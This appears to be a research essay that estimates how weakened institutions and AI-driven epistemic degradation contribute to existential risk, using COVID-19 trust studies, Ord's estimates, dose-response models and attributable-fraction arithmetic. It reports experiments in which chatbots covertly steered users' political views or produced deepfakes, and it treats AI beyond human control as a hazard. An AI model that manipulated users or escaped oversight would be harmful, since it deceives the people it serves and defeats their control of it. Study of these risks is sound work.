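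The results for trust between people are less consistent. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* reports that American counties with more social trust had fewer COVID-19 deaths, after adjustment for income, age, political leaning and other differences. But Elgar, Stefaniak and Wohl, in *Response to Lindström (2020) on "The trouble with trust"*, report that deaths in 84 countries rose faster where people trusted one another more, and also where they had less confidence in state institutions. Casey describes one possible reason for the first pattern, which is that people who trust their neighbours may see more of them and take fewer precautions.

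da Silva, Novaes and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of social cohesion and risk communication on excess mortality*, let a statistical procedure choose which of many variables to keep. Trust in politicians remained in their model of excess deaths for 2021, but not in those for 2020 and 2022, and no measure of trust remained in their model of infections. Procedures like this can give unstable results when the variables are closely related. Their models also linked higher excess deaths to more transparent government and to lower unemployment, and few people would recommend secrecy or unemployment as protection against a virus.

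Researchers have challenged the finding about preparedness too. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports an analysis that separated islands from other places, because islands could close their borders. Among 142 places that were not islands, each additional ten points on the Global Health Security Index, a measure of preparedness, predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, or about 14% of their average of 193. The part of the index that covers governance, social cohesion and trust had the strongest relationship with deaths. Record-keeping could hide this benefit, because a country that counts more of its dead can appear to have handled a pandemic worse. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) concluded that preparation made countries' data more complete. Bollyky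 and colleagues corrected for missing deaths, but they used a model to do so.

Together, these studies make it likely that trusted governments limited the spread of COVID-19 somewhat better than others, especially in the first year. I would put little weight on the exact figure of 12.9%, and even less on the 40.3%.

### From fewer infections to a lower risk of extinction

Higher trust seems to have reduced the number of people who caught COVID-19, but the disease still became global even though some countries had high trust. A 12.9% reduction in infections is therefore not the same as a 12.9% reduction in g, the chance that a catastrophe becomes global.

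Small differences in behaviour matter most when an outbreak is close to dying out. If each infected person infects 1.1 others on average, a 13% cut in transmission lowers that to 0.96, and the outbreak fades away. If each infects three others, the same cut leaves 2.6, and the disease still spreads widely. The ratio for g could therefore be far above 1.15 for a pathogen that governments can barely contain and close to 1 for one that spreads very easily.

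Behaviour might also differ in a far deadlier pandemic. People who distrust their government might still stay at home if half of those infected were dying. But essential workers would also have more reason to stay at home, and keeping food and power supplies running could take a great deal of trust. Ord had expected humanity to unite against an obvious common threat, but after COVID-19 he concluded that such unity lasts only a few months before people divide along the usual national and political lines.

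### Adding the hazards together

With a ratio for each hazard, the sum itself is easy. The only complication is that Ord's figures describe the world as it is, with its institutions as weak as they are. The contribution of that weakness is therefore the hazard's present risk minus the same risk divided by the ratio. As the baseline, imagine that every country's institutions were as trusted and capable as those of today's best quarter. The ratios here are assumptions:

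| Hazard | Ord's 2020 estimate | Assumed risk ratio | Contribution of weakened institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beyond human control | 10% | 1.1 | 0.9 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1.5 | 1.1 points |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 2 | 0.05 points |
| Total | | | 2.1 points |

On these assumptions, weakened institutions account for about an eighth of Ord's total risk of one in six. The risk ratio of 1.5 for pandemics is roughly what would result if failure were 15% more likely at each of the three layers (prevention, response and resilience), since 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 is 1.52. At best, the COVID-19 research supports a ratio of about 1.15 for response. Using the same figure for prevention and resilience is a guess. If institutions affected only response, their contribution through pandemics would fall from 1.1 percentage points to 0.4.

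The ratio for nuclear war is the highest in the table but hardly affects the total. Even if better institutions could make nuclear war impossible, they would remove only 0.1 points. The ratio for AI affects the total more than any other number in the calculation, but it has the least evidence behind it. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.3 increases AI's part from 0.9 to 2.3 points and the total from 2.1 to 3.5, which would be about a fifth of all existential risk. Nobody has data that could distinguish 1.1 from 1.3, because no government has yet had to stop an AI that was beyond human control.

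Either value is defensible. Governments might matter little if the outcome depends on whether a few companies solve a technical problem in time, but a great deal if the companies could solve it and won't take the time unless someone makes them. A forecaster who thinks one of these cases is closer to the truth should choose the ratio accordingly, and should expect people who disagree to get different totals.

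Adding the hazards also counts some futures twice. A pandemic can't end a civilization that AI has already destroyed, so preventing one catastrophe sometimes means another happens instead. If the three hazards are independent, better institutions would lower the combined risk by 1.9 points instead of 2.1. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the ratios.

### What Ord's figures include and how they have aged

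The table leaves out two of Ord's larger categories. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports that he put the risk from unforeseen human-caused hazards at about one in 30, and the risk from a group of others, including nanotechnology and dystopian societies, at about one in 50. With a ratio of 1.5, these would add another 1.8 points, nearly doubling the total. But weakened institutions could lower the risk of a permanent dictatorship (a ratio below 1), because an efficient and trusted state might be very good at keeping a dictator in power. Climate change and other environmental damage, at about one in 1,000 each, make little difference.

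The same discussion shows that it is unclear what the 10% for AI covers. It might include only AI that seizes control, or also people misusing AI, a gradual handover of power, and AI that makes nuclear war more likely by unsettling military strategy. Institutions probably have more influence over misuse than over a sudden seizure of control, so the right ratio depends on what the 10% includes. If it includes nuclear wars that AI helped to start, the table may count those wars twice.

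Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If all three in the table were off by that much in the same direction, the contribution of weakened institutions would be as low as 0.7 points or as high as 6.2, even with the ratios fixed. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the literature, also finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of extinction. However, existential catastrophe also includes outcomes that leave survivors.

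The estimates are also from 2020. When Ord revisited them in 2024, he thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenarios, and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Institutions could have contributed only to the lower emissions, since the narrower range reflects better knowledge of an existing danger.

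He believed nuclear risk had risen, partly because the institutions that limit it had weakened. The last treaty restricting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had ended its support. Yet tripling the nuclear estimate to 0.3% would add only 0.1 points to the total in the table.

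Ord's news about pandemics was mixed. Companies developed several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, while experts had expected at least a couple of years. But the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disappointed him. He mentioned the hypothesis that both once had the necessary skills but lost them over decades without a serious test. He was also surprised by how little Britain and the United States spent afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic.

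Ord saw some changes that lowered the risk from AI and others that raised it. *The Precipice* had focused on AI agents that pursue their own goals. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which had learned much about human values from human writing and were not agents unless someone made them so. Companies have since done this on a large scale. Ord also noted that the race to build advanced AI had spread from a few specialized laboratories to the largest companies in the world. Anyone repeating the calculation now should replace the 10% with a current estimate before refining anything else.

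### How much of the weakness is due to AI

The 2.1 points cover all institutional weakness, much of which predates modern AI. Estimating AI's part requires knowing how much AI changes the chance of failure at each layer. Kulveit and colleagues, Jedlička, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who make the best-known arguments on the subject, describe ways institutions could weaken or recover, but none of them estimated that change or measured how much AI had affected any government's ability to act.

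Some argue that AI could also strengthen institutions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expected automation to create larger systems with no people involved in their decisions, which might let failures spread before anyone could react, but they also noted that better technology and institutions could make the response faster. Suppose AI makes failures of prevention 5% more likely and failures of response 10% less likely, and has no effect on resilience. The risk from that hazard would then fall by 5.5%. If the two percentages were swapped, it would rise by 4.5%. Whether AI adds to the risk therefore depends on how much it weakens one part of government and how much it strengthens another.

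Researchers could measure some of the missing quantities. They could randomly vary how much AI-generated political material people see and then ask those people how much they trust the government. They could also compare public agencies that adopted AI at different times. They would have to choose the outcome carefully, because an agency that processes forms faster with AI may be no better at containing an outbreak.

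An estimator could then put a measured change in trust into the pandemic part of the calculation and use the COVID-19 studies for the next step. For now, they can only assume a figure. If AI had caused a tenth of the present weakness, and the risk rose in proportion, AI would add about 0.2 points through institutions, or 0.35 points if the ratio for AI beyond human control were 1.3. Better data on trust would not show which figure is closer, because the two differ only in how much institutions affect the danger from AI itself.

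## Relating the amount of epistemic degradation to the amount of risk

The estimate for weakened institutions compared today's institutions with better ones. We can't use it to predict how risk would change if institutions became somewhat worse, because that depends on how quickly risk grows with the amount of the stressor. Epidemiologists describe this relation with a dose-response curve, which gives the probability of an outcome at each level of exposure. For smoking, the dose might be cigarettes per day, and the curve shows how much more often people who smoke twenty get lung cancer than people who smoke five.

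Epistemic degradation, the loss of a society's ability to form accurate shared beliefs and act on them, also varies in degree. A society can lose one part of this ability without losing the others. For example, people may all agree that a new disease is harmless when it isn't, or they may know that it is dangerous and still fail to act.

### Choosing a dose

False content is the easiest thing to count, for example as the number of fabricated stories, images and videos the average person sees in a week. Even that number is hard to find out, so people use substitutes such as spending. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) does this for American political advertising. But spending doesn't measure how many viewers paid attention, and an advertisement made with AI need not contain anything false.

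Trust is closer to what matters, but less trust is not always worse, since people should distrust a source that lies to them. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real as well as fall for fakes. Suppose that people believe 80% of true reports and 40% of false ones, then become warier after seeing many fakes and believe only 60% and 20%. A survey that counted only false beliefs would show a large improvement, but people would now reject twice as many true reports, one of which might be a warning about a pandemic.

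Polarization measures whether people share beliefs, but they can share false ones, and a country that disagrees bitterly about taxes may still agree about quarantine. The quality of decisions affects the risk of catastrophe most directly. A researcher could measure, for example, how long governments take to act on a confirmed warning. But response time also depends on money, law and who is in office, and emergencies are too rare to provide many measurements.

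These four measures are stages of one path. False content may reduce justified trust and divide people, which may lead to worse decisions, so the later stages mediate the effects of the earlier ones. An estimator has to choose one stage as the dose and use it throughout. Researchers also need to measure it the same way everywhere, but epistemic degradation has no common reference method yet. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) illustrates the need for one with the example of cholesterol. Early tests were too inaccurate to compare populations reliably, and the link with heart disease became dependable only after a standardization programme gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method.

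### Exposure among people who don't use AI

Air pollution researchers distinguish the pollution in a city's air from the amount that each resident breathes in. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI's effects on health. Personal exposure comes from AI that someone chooses to use, such as a chatbot. Ambient exposure comes from AI that shapes everyone's surroundings, for instance by ranking news or helping an insurer decide on claims. In a survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but the other 43% still had ambient exposure.

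People also affect one another's exposure. Suppose half of a population uses chatbots, and this makes users 4 percentage points worse at telling true reports from false ones. Users repeat what they have read, which makes everyone else 3 points worse. A study comparing users with non-users would find a difference of 1 point, although the population as a whole had become 3.5 points worse. Comparing whole communities would avoid this error. Parikh and colleagues suggest using natural experiments, such as a new law or a change in a platform's safety filters. But a single update can reach users in every country at once, which leaves no unexposed community for comparison.

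The exposure also keeps changing. A chatbot adapts to each user, and its developer may replace the underlying model between one survey and the next, so an hour of use may not be the same exposure in both surveys. A dose-response curve for the models of 2025 may therefore be wrong for those of 2027. Parikh and colleagues say that the curve for AI and health is unknown, and expect it may not rise steadily, because moderate use could be beneficial and extreme use harmful.

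Counting incidents does not avoid these problems. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of reported incidents can rise because journalists report more of them, because more people use AI, or because each use has become more dangerous. They searched an incident database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of cases rose from 2 to somewhere between about 10,000 and 110,000, because one entry can describe many cases. They estimate exposure and harm separately, and give no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

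### Five shapes for the curve

Let the dose be 1 at the present level of epistemic degradation and 0 if there were none. Suppose that without AI it would be 0.7. AI then supplies 30% of the dose, but its share of the harm depends on the shape of the curve. If f(x) is the excess risk at dose x, meaning the risk above what it would be at a dose of 0:

AI's share = (f(1) − f(0.7)) / f(1)

| Shape of the curve | Excess risk at dose x | AI's share |
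|---|---|---|
| Levels off | √x | 16% |
| Linear | x | 30% |
| Convex | x² | 51% |
| Falls, then rises | 2x² − x | 72% |
| Threshold at 0.8 | 0 below 0.8, 1 above it | 100% |

If epistemic degradation adds two percentage points to existential risk, AI accounts for 0.6 points under the linear model, about 1 point under the square-law model and the full 2 points under the threshold model.

The curve would be linear if each additional false belief did the same amount of harm, and it would level off if the first few did most of the harm. A convex curve gets steeper as the dose rises, which can happen when a society has more than one safeguard. Suppose a false alarm about a foreign attack starts a war only if both the press and the intelligence services fail to correct it. If each safeguard's chance of failing is proportional to the dose, and the failures are independent, the chance that both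 fail is proportional to the square of the dose.

Vaccination provides an example of a threshold. Suppose that each person with a disease would infect three others if nobody were immune, and that a vaccine blocks infection completely. With 80% of people vaccinated, each case leads to 0.6 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. If false stories reduce vaccination to 70%, each case leads to 0.9 new ones, and the outbreak still dies out. If they reduce it to 60%, each case leads to 1.2 new ones, and the disease spreads.

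The non-monotone curve falls before it rises. A little exposure to fakes might teach people to check what they see, which would make some exposure safer than none. In the table, the safest dose is 0.25. Using that dose as the baseline instead of zero lowers AI's share from 72% to 64%.

With a threshold, AI's share of the excess risk depends heavily on where the threshold is. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.8, society would have crossed it without AI, and AI's share would be zero. Someone who thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 should give a 30% chance that it is in the range AI added, which leads to the same expected share as a straight line. But many people who believe in a threshold also believe that society was safely below it before modern AI, and they should attribute all of the excess risk to AI.

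### Extrapolating up instead of down

The best-known dispute about dose-response curves concerns radiation. Large doses clearly cause cancer, and much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Below about 100 millisieverts, or several decades of natural background radiation, any additional cancers are too few to detect reliably. Regulators usually assume that the risk is proportional to the dose down to zero. Under that assumption, and at the common figure of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, giving one millisievert to each of ten million people would cause 500 deaths, but it might cause none if there is a threshold below which radiation is harmless.

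In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies supported the straight-line model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine had argued that this model probably overstated the danger of very small doses, because cells repair some of the damage. Some researchers think that small doses are even protective. The dispute has lasted for decades, although researchers have data on many thousands of people exposed to radiation.

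For epistemic degradation, researchers have to extrapolate from low doses to high ones. They can observe mild stress, such as an election with some fake videos in it, and want to estimate the risk from conditions bad enough to contribute to a catastrophe. This is considerably harder than extrapolating from high doses to low ones. If the excess risk is known to be 5 percentage points at a dose of 1, then at a dose of 0.2 it is 1 point if risk rises in proportion to dose, 0.2 if it rises with the square of the dose and 0.04 if it rises with the cube. Choosing the wrong curve therefore produces an error of less than 1 point. But if the excess risk is known to be 0.2 points at a dose of 0.2, the same three curves give 1, 5 and 25 points at a dose of 1.

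If there is a threshold above a dose of 0.2, we could observe no effect and still not know how dangerous higher doses are. Whether or not there is a threshold, data from mild conditions fit many curves equally well, so the choice of curve has to rest on an explanation of how the harm happens, such as two safeguards both having to fail.

### One conversation and eight weeks of hints

Most of the experimental evidence is about persuasion, which is not the same as degradation because AI can also persuade people of the truth. In nine trials of conversations with AI about conspiracy theories, belief in the theories fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.) But the experiments show how far AI can move beliefs, which limits how much damage it could do through persuasion.

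A single conversation with an AI can change people's opinions substantially. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a written message, a difference of 2.9 percentage points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one. The kinds of conversation that changed opinions most did not reliably produce the most signatures, so a dose measured by changes in opinion might poorly predict what people do.

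Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. On British policy questions, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions. Its advantage seems to have come from the amount of text it produced, since its messages averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had been coached on its methods.

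The more worrying finding for epistemic degradation is that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinions better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false. However, AI's effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants surveyed again five to ten months later.

Participants in these experiments were paid and had agreed to a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used a chatbot the researchers had built for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government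 payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

| | Eight weeks of hints | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the relevant text | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Effect on opinions, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a hypothetical vote | 1 point | 21 points |

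The hints had little effect partly because few people received many of them. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even among people who encountered it, views moved only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it.

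Velez and colleagues also ran a rough dose-response test. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would have to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the first group. The dose-response curve therefore looks flat, but the test covered only the narrow range from about one brief mention to two.

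A weak effect on everyone can do more total harm than a strong effect on a few, as Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues (2024) point out in *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies*. If one voter in a hundred had an open conversation that worked as it did in the experiment, the average shift would be 0.21 points. Hints to every voter would shift the average by about 1 point, but the 95% range for that estimate is −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

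The experiment covered one issue and a chatbot with one changed instruction. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change, which suggests that hints about abortion or immigration would change opinions even less. But a company could train a model to be persuasive instead of just instructing it, and no one has tested what happens when people rely on such a model for years.

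### Are fears of AI misinformation overblown?

Several researchers thought early on that AI would damage public knowledge less than many people feared. *Misinformation reloaded?* examined claims that generative AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalization of misinformation, and judged the resulting fears overblown. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* argues that the main obstacle to spreading falsehoods is distribution. AI lowers the cost of producing a false story but not the cost of getting it to people. After the 2024 elections, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results, partly because it is hard to persuade large numbers of voters by any method.

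The distribution argument is weaker for chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week, so a company that wanted to mislead its users would already have an audience. But Velez and colleagues tested this situation and found a small effect, so the sceptics' conclusion is better supported than this argument for it.

The American midterms of 2026 are a more recent case. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that James Talarico was among the candidates whom deepfakes depicted most often. Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas. His win is weak evidence by itself that the deepfakes had little effect, because nobody knows how many votes he would have received without them. An effect of one percentage point would be almost impossible to detect in a single election result.

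AI may also help people resist falsehoods. In tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, popular chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories. But *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. An hour with a chatbot could leave a person better or worse informed, depending on what they asked.

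On the evidence so far, the sceptics are probably right that AI falsehoods have not decided major elections. But elections are a limited test, because they show only whether many people changed their minds in the same direction by a particular date. Epistemic degradation could also be a slow loss of confidence in genuine evidence, or shifts in opinion that cancel out on average.

### The missing measurement

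A complete estimate would cover how exposure changes beliefs, how beliefs change decisions, and how decisions lead to catastrophe. The persuasion experiments measure the first step for individuals. The COVID-19 studies give some evidence about how trust affects the spread of disease. Nobody has measured how much a population's beliefs would have to change before governments or the public failed to prevent an existential catastrophe that they would otherwise have prevented.

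The size of a change in beliefs doesn't by itself determine how much existential risk it adds. Suppose that a legislature needs majority support before it will pay for protection against engineered pandemics. A one-point fall in support makes no difference if support is 60%, but ends the programme if support is 50.5%. Even then, the existential risk would change only if a dangerous pathogen appeared and the programme would have stopped it. A persuasion effect of 0.034 standard deviations could therefore add no risk, or add serious risk in a country where a crucial decision was nearly balanced.

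Emergency exercises could help fill part of this gap. Researchers could give groups of officials and citizens the same simulated outbreak, vary how much false information each group receives, and record how long each group takes to agree on a response. This would produce a dose-response curve for decision time, including at doses far higher than any real society has experienced. The curve would not show whether a slow response leads to extinction, and participants may behave differently because they know that nobody is dying.

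### Kasirzadeh's accumulating disruptions

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes a way that modest damage could end in catastrophe. In its accumulative hypothesis, many small disruptions from ordinary AI systems gradually make society less able to recover from shocks, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with a decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt disaster.

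The argument uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance begins in one place, such as automated trading, and spreads through connections between the economy, politics and the military. Feedback can amplify the disturbance, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Beyond a critical threshold, a small further disturbance can abruptly change the whole system.

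Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has damaged trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents, markets crash, and riots follow. Because people no longer believe the same things, governments can't restore order or coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

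The attack in this scenario is so large that it would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To estimate how much the accumulated damage adds to the risk, we would need to know the chance of permanent collapse after the same attack in both a damaged society and a healthy one. If the chance were 4% in the damaged society and 3% in the healthy one, most of the risk would come from the attack itself. If it were 4% and 0.01%, almost all of the risk would come from the accumulated damage. The scenario is a thought experiment and doesn't provide either number.

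Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as was clear when COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might spread worldwide, but not why it would be permanent, and the world did recover from that disruption. The second objection is that such a complicated process may be impossible to track. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring. That is fair as a plan for research, but a process that nobody can yet track is hard to include in an estimate. Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the threshold lies or say which warning signs would show that society was approaching it.

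### Telling a threshold from a gradual curve

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, societies should cope about equally well with similar shocks until epistemic degradation reaches a threshold, and much worse beyond it. If risk instead rises gradually, they should cope a little worse with each increase in degradation. Researchers could compare how regions with different levels of degradation recover from similar power cuts, floods or outbreaks, but they would need many cases near the threshold and don't know where it is.

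Recovery times may provide an earlier sign. Some systems, including certain lakes and fisheries, recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Suppose that trust in official information falls after a minor scandal. It will be halfway recovered after one month if it regains half of the remaining loss each month, but only after more than six months if it regains a tenth. If recovery times grew steadily longer over many small scandals, that would be some evidence of a threshold ahead, but not proof, because the scandals might be getting worse. A large enough shock can also push a system over a threshold without warning.

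A third kind of evidence would come from reducing the dose. If the dose-response curve is gradual and reversible, removing the cause undoes the harm, but past a tipping point the harm may persist, as when a lake stays murky after farmers stop polluting it. If a country restricted AI-generated political content and trust returned to its earlier level, that would be evidence against the country having passed a tipping point. If trust stayed low, the country might have passed one, or AI might never have caused the fall in trust.

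Averaging across countries can hide thresholds. If ten countries each failed abruptly, the first at a dose of 0.1, the second at 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, the share that had failed would rise in even steps with the dose, and a researcher who pooled them would draw a nearly straight line. Errors in measuring the dose blur a threshold in the same way. Following each country over time is therefore better than comparing many countries at once.

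Even a clear result from countries might not apply to the whole world. When one country's institutions fail, its neighbours can send aid and preserve knowledge, so the country may recover from damage that would be permanent if it happened everywhere. Because of this help, the global threshold could be higher than any national one, but it could be lower if failures spread across borders. Until someone can narrow this down, an estimate of AI's contribution through epistemic degradation should give the result for several curves. In the earlier example, the linear, square and threshold curves give a range from 0.6 to 2 percentage points, even if everyone agrees on the dose and the total harm.

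## Combining several stressors

Someone who has estimated the risk from an arms race and the risk from epistemic degradation can't simply add the two figures. If a race is dangerous partly because people no longer know which reports about a rival to believe, some of the same catastrophes appear in both estimates. An invented example shows how large the overlap can be:

| Existential risk | No arms race | Arms race |
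|---|---|---|
| No epistemic degradation | 5% | 8% |
| Epistemic degradation | 7% | 16% |

If all the differences are causal and the actual world has both stressors, removing only the race would lower the risk from 16% to 7%, a reduction of 56%. Removing only the degradation would lower it to 8%, a reduction of 50%. These attributable fractions sum to 106%, but removing both stressors would lower the risk to 5%, a reduction of only 69%.

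### Catastrophes that need two causes

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published a model in 1976 that explains how such fractions can add up to more than 100%. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the outcome, and calls each condition in the set a component cause. In the paper's example, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and years later the person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. If both the bad balance and the ice were necessary for the fall, preventing either would have prevented the broken hip, so each accounts for 100% of the injury.

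An existential catastrophe could also need several components. Perhaps a false report of an attack starts a nuclear war only if officials believe the report and have missiles ready to launch at once. Epistemic degradation makes the belief more likely, and an arms race makes the readiness more likely. The simplest account of the 16 catastrophes in 100 futures with both stressors is this:

| What the catastrophe needs | Number | Prevented by removing the race | Prevented by removing the degradation |
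|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stressor | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The race only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The degradation only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both stressors | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 8 |

The six catastrophes that need both stressors count towards both fractions. Rothman and Greenland point out that the sum of such fractions has no upper limit. If every catastrophe needed the same five stressors, each stressor would have a fraction of 100%, and the sum would be 500%.

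They describe a dispute from the 1970s in which people overlooked this. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and replied that much less than 40% was left. The 40% may well have been too high, but the critics' reply didn't show that, because a cancer that would not have occurred without both smoking and asbestos counts toward both percentages. AI beyond human control makes up 60% of Ord's total, but it would be just as wrong to conclude that arms races and distrust can account for at most 40%, because an arms race might contribute to most of the catastrophes in the 60%.

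Adjusting the estimate for each stressor for the other corrects for confounding, but it doesn't remove the overlap between the two estimates. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, cite a study of a childhood brain tumour that attributed 55.8% of cases to birthweight and 52.1% to the mother's consumption of processed lunchmeat. The researchers had adjusted each figure for the other risk factor, but the figures still summed to 108%, whereas the two factors together accounted for 79.1% of cases.

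The separate fractions can also sum to less than the joint one when the causes are redundant, as in the cases Gatto and Campbell studied. If the risk were 5% with neither stressor and 10% with either or both, removing only one stressor would leave the risk at 10%, so each separate fraction would be zero. Removing both would halve the risk, so the joint fraction would be 50%.

### How much of the risk is due to interaction

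In the main example, a race alone raises the risk from 5% to 8%, degradation alone raises it to 7%, and the two together raise it to 16%. The separate effects are therefore 3 and 2 percentage points, and the joint effect is 11. The interaction, which is the excess over the sum of the separate effects, is 6 points. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) divides the joint effect in the same way, which here assigns 27% of it to the race alone, 18% to degradation alone and 55% to the interaction. The earlier calculation for great-power war also had an interaction, but within one pathway.

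VanderWeele and Knol show that the 6 points are the minimum number of catastrophes that need both stressors, not the exact number given in the table above. This minimum holds only if neither stressor ever prevents a catastrophe. If either stressor would be enough by itself in 2 of the 100 futures, for example, the four risks would stay the same only if 8 catastrophes needed both. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, give a case in which the interaction is zero although half of the people fall ill only because they had both exposures. If a race sometimes prevents a catastrophe, for instance by stopping one power from ruling the world forever, the guaranteed minimum falls to 16 − 8 − 7, or one future in 100.

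Stressors can also interact without affecting each other. Suppose every catastrophe requires both an accident and a failure to contain it. If a race makes the accident 1.6 times as likely and degradation independently makes the failure 1.4 times as likely, the joint risk is 5% × 1.6 × 1.4, or 11.2%, which includes an interaction of 1.2 points. The other 4.8 points in the example need another explanation. For instance, officials in a race may have less time to check what they are told.

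The size of the interaction matters for deciding where to act. VanderWeele and Knol report data on lung cancer in which asbestos raised the risk from 0.11% to 0.67% for non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.5% for smokers. The risk ratio is larger for non-smokers, but removing asbestos from the homes of 1,000 smokers would prevent about 36 cancers, compared with about 6 for 1,000 non-smokers. In the main example, preventing a race lowers the risk by 9 points where there is epistemic degradation and by 3 where there is none.

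### A common shortcut

Researchers who have only the separate fractions often combine them with a product formula:

joint fraction = 1 − (1 − AF1)(1 − AF2)

In the main example, this formula gives 1 − 0.44 × 0.50, or 78%, instead of the correct 69%. It implies that removing both stressors would leave a risk of 3.5%, which is lower than the 5% risk with neither. The result is wrong because removing the degradation halves the risk only when there is a race. Without the race, removing the degradation lowers the risk from 7% to 5%, or by 29%.

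For people or futures that have both exposures, the formula is exact if the risk ratio for both together equals the product of the separate ratios. The next table compares the main example with Rothman and Greenland's hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer and with the asbestos data:

| | Separate risk ratios | Their product | Actual joint ratio | Joint fraction by the formula | Correct joint fraction |
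|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and degradation | 1.6 and 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 78% | 69% |
| Smoking and alcohol | 4 and 3 | 12 | 12 | 92% | 92% |
| Smoking and asbestos | 8.6 and 6.1 | 53 | 41 | 97% | 98% |

When some people have only one exposure or neither, the formula also requires the exposures to occur independently. In *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, Erren and Morfeld (2011) imagine one exposure that affects 20% of people and doubles their risk, and another that affects a different 30% and triples theirs. Levin's formula gives attributable fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%. The product formula combines these into 47.9%, but the correct joint fraction is 44.4%.

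Part of that error comes from Levin's formula, which treats everyone without one exposure as a fair comparison group even though many of them have the other. The correct separate fractions are 11.1% and 33.3%. They sum to 44.4% because nobody has both exposures. Applied to these fractions, the product formula gives 40.7%, which is too low, because it assumes the exposures are independent. Arms races and epistemic degradation probably tend to occur together, which violates that assumption in the opposite way. The formula also assumes that removing one stressor leaves the other unchanged.

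### Removing the stressors in order

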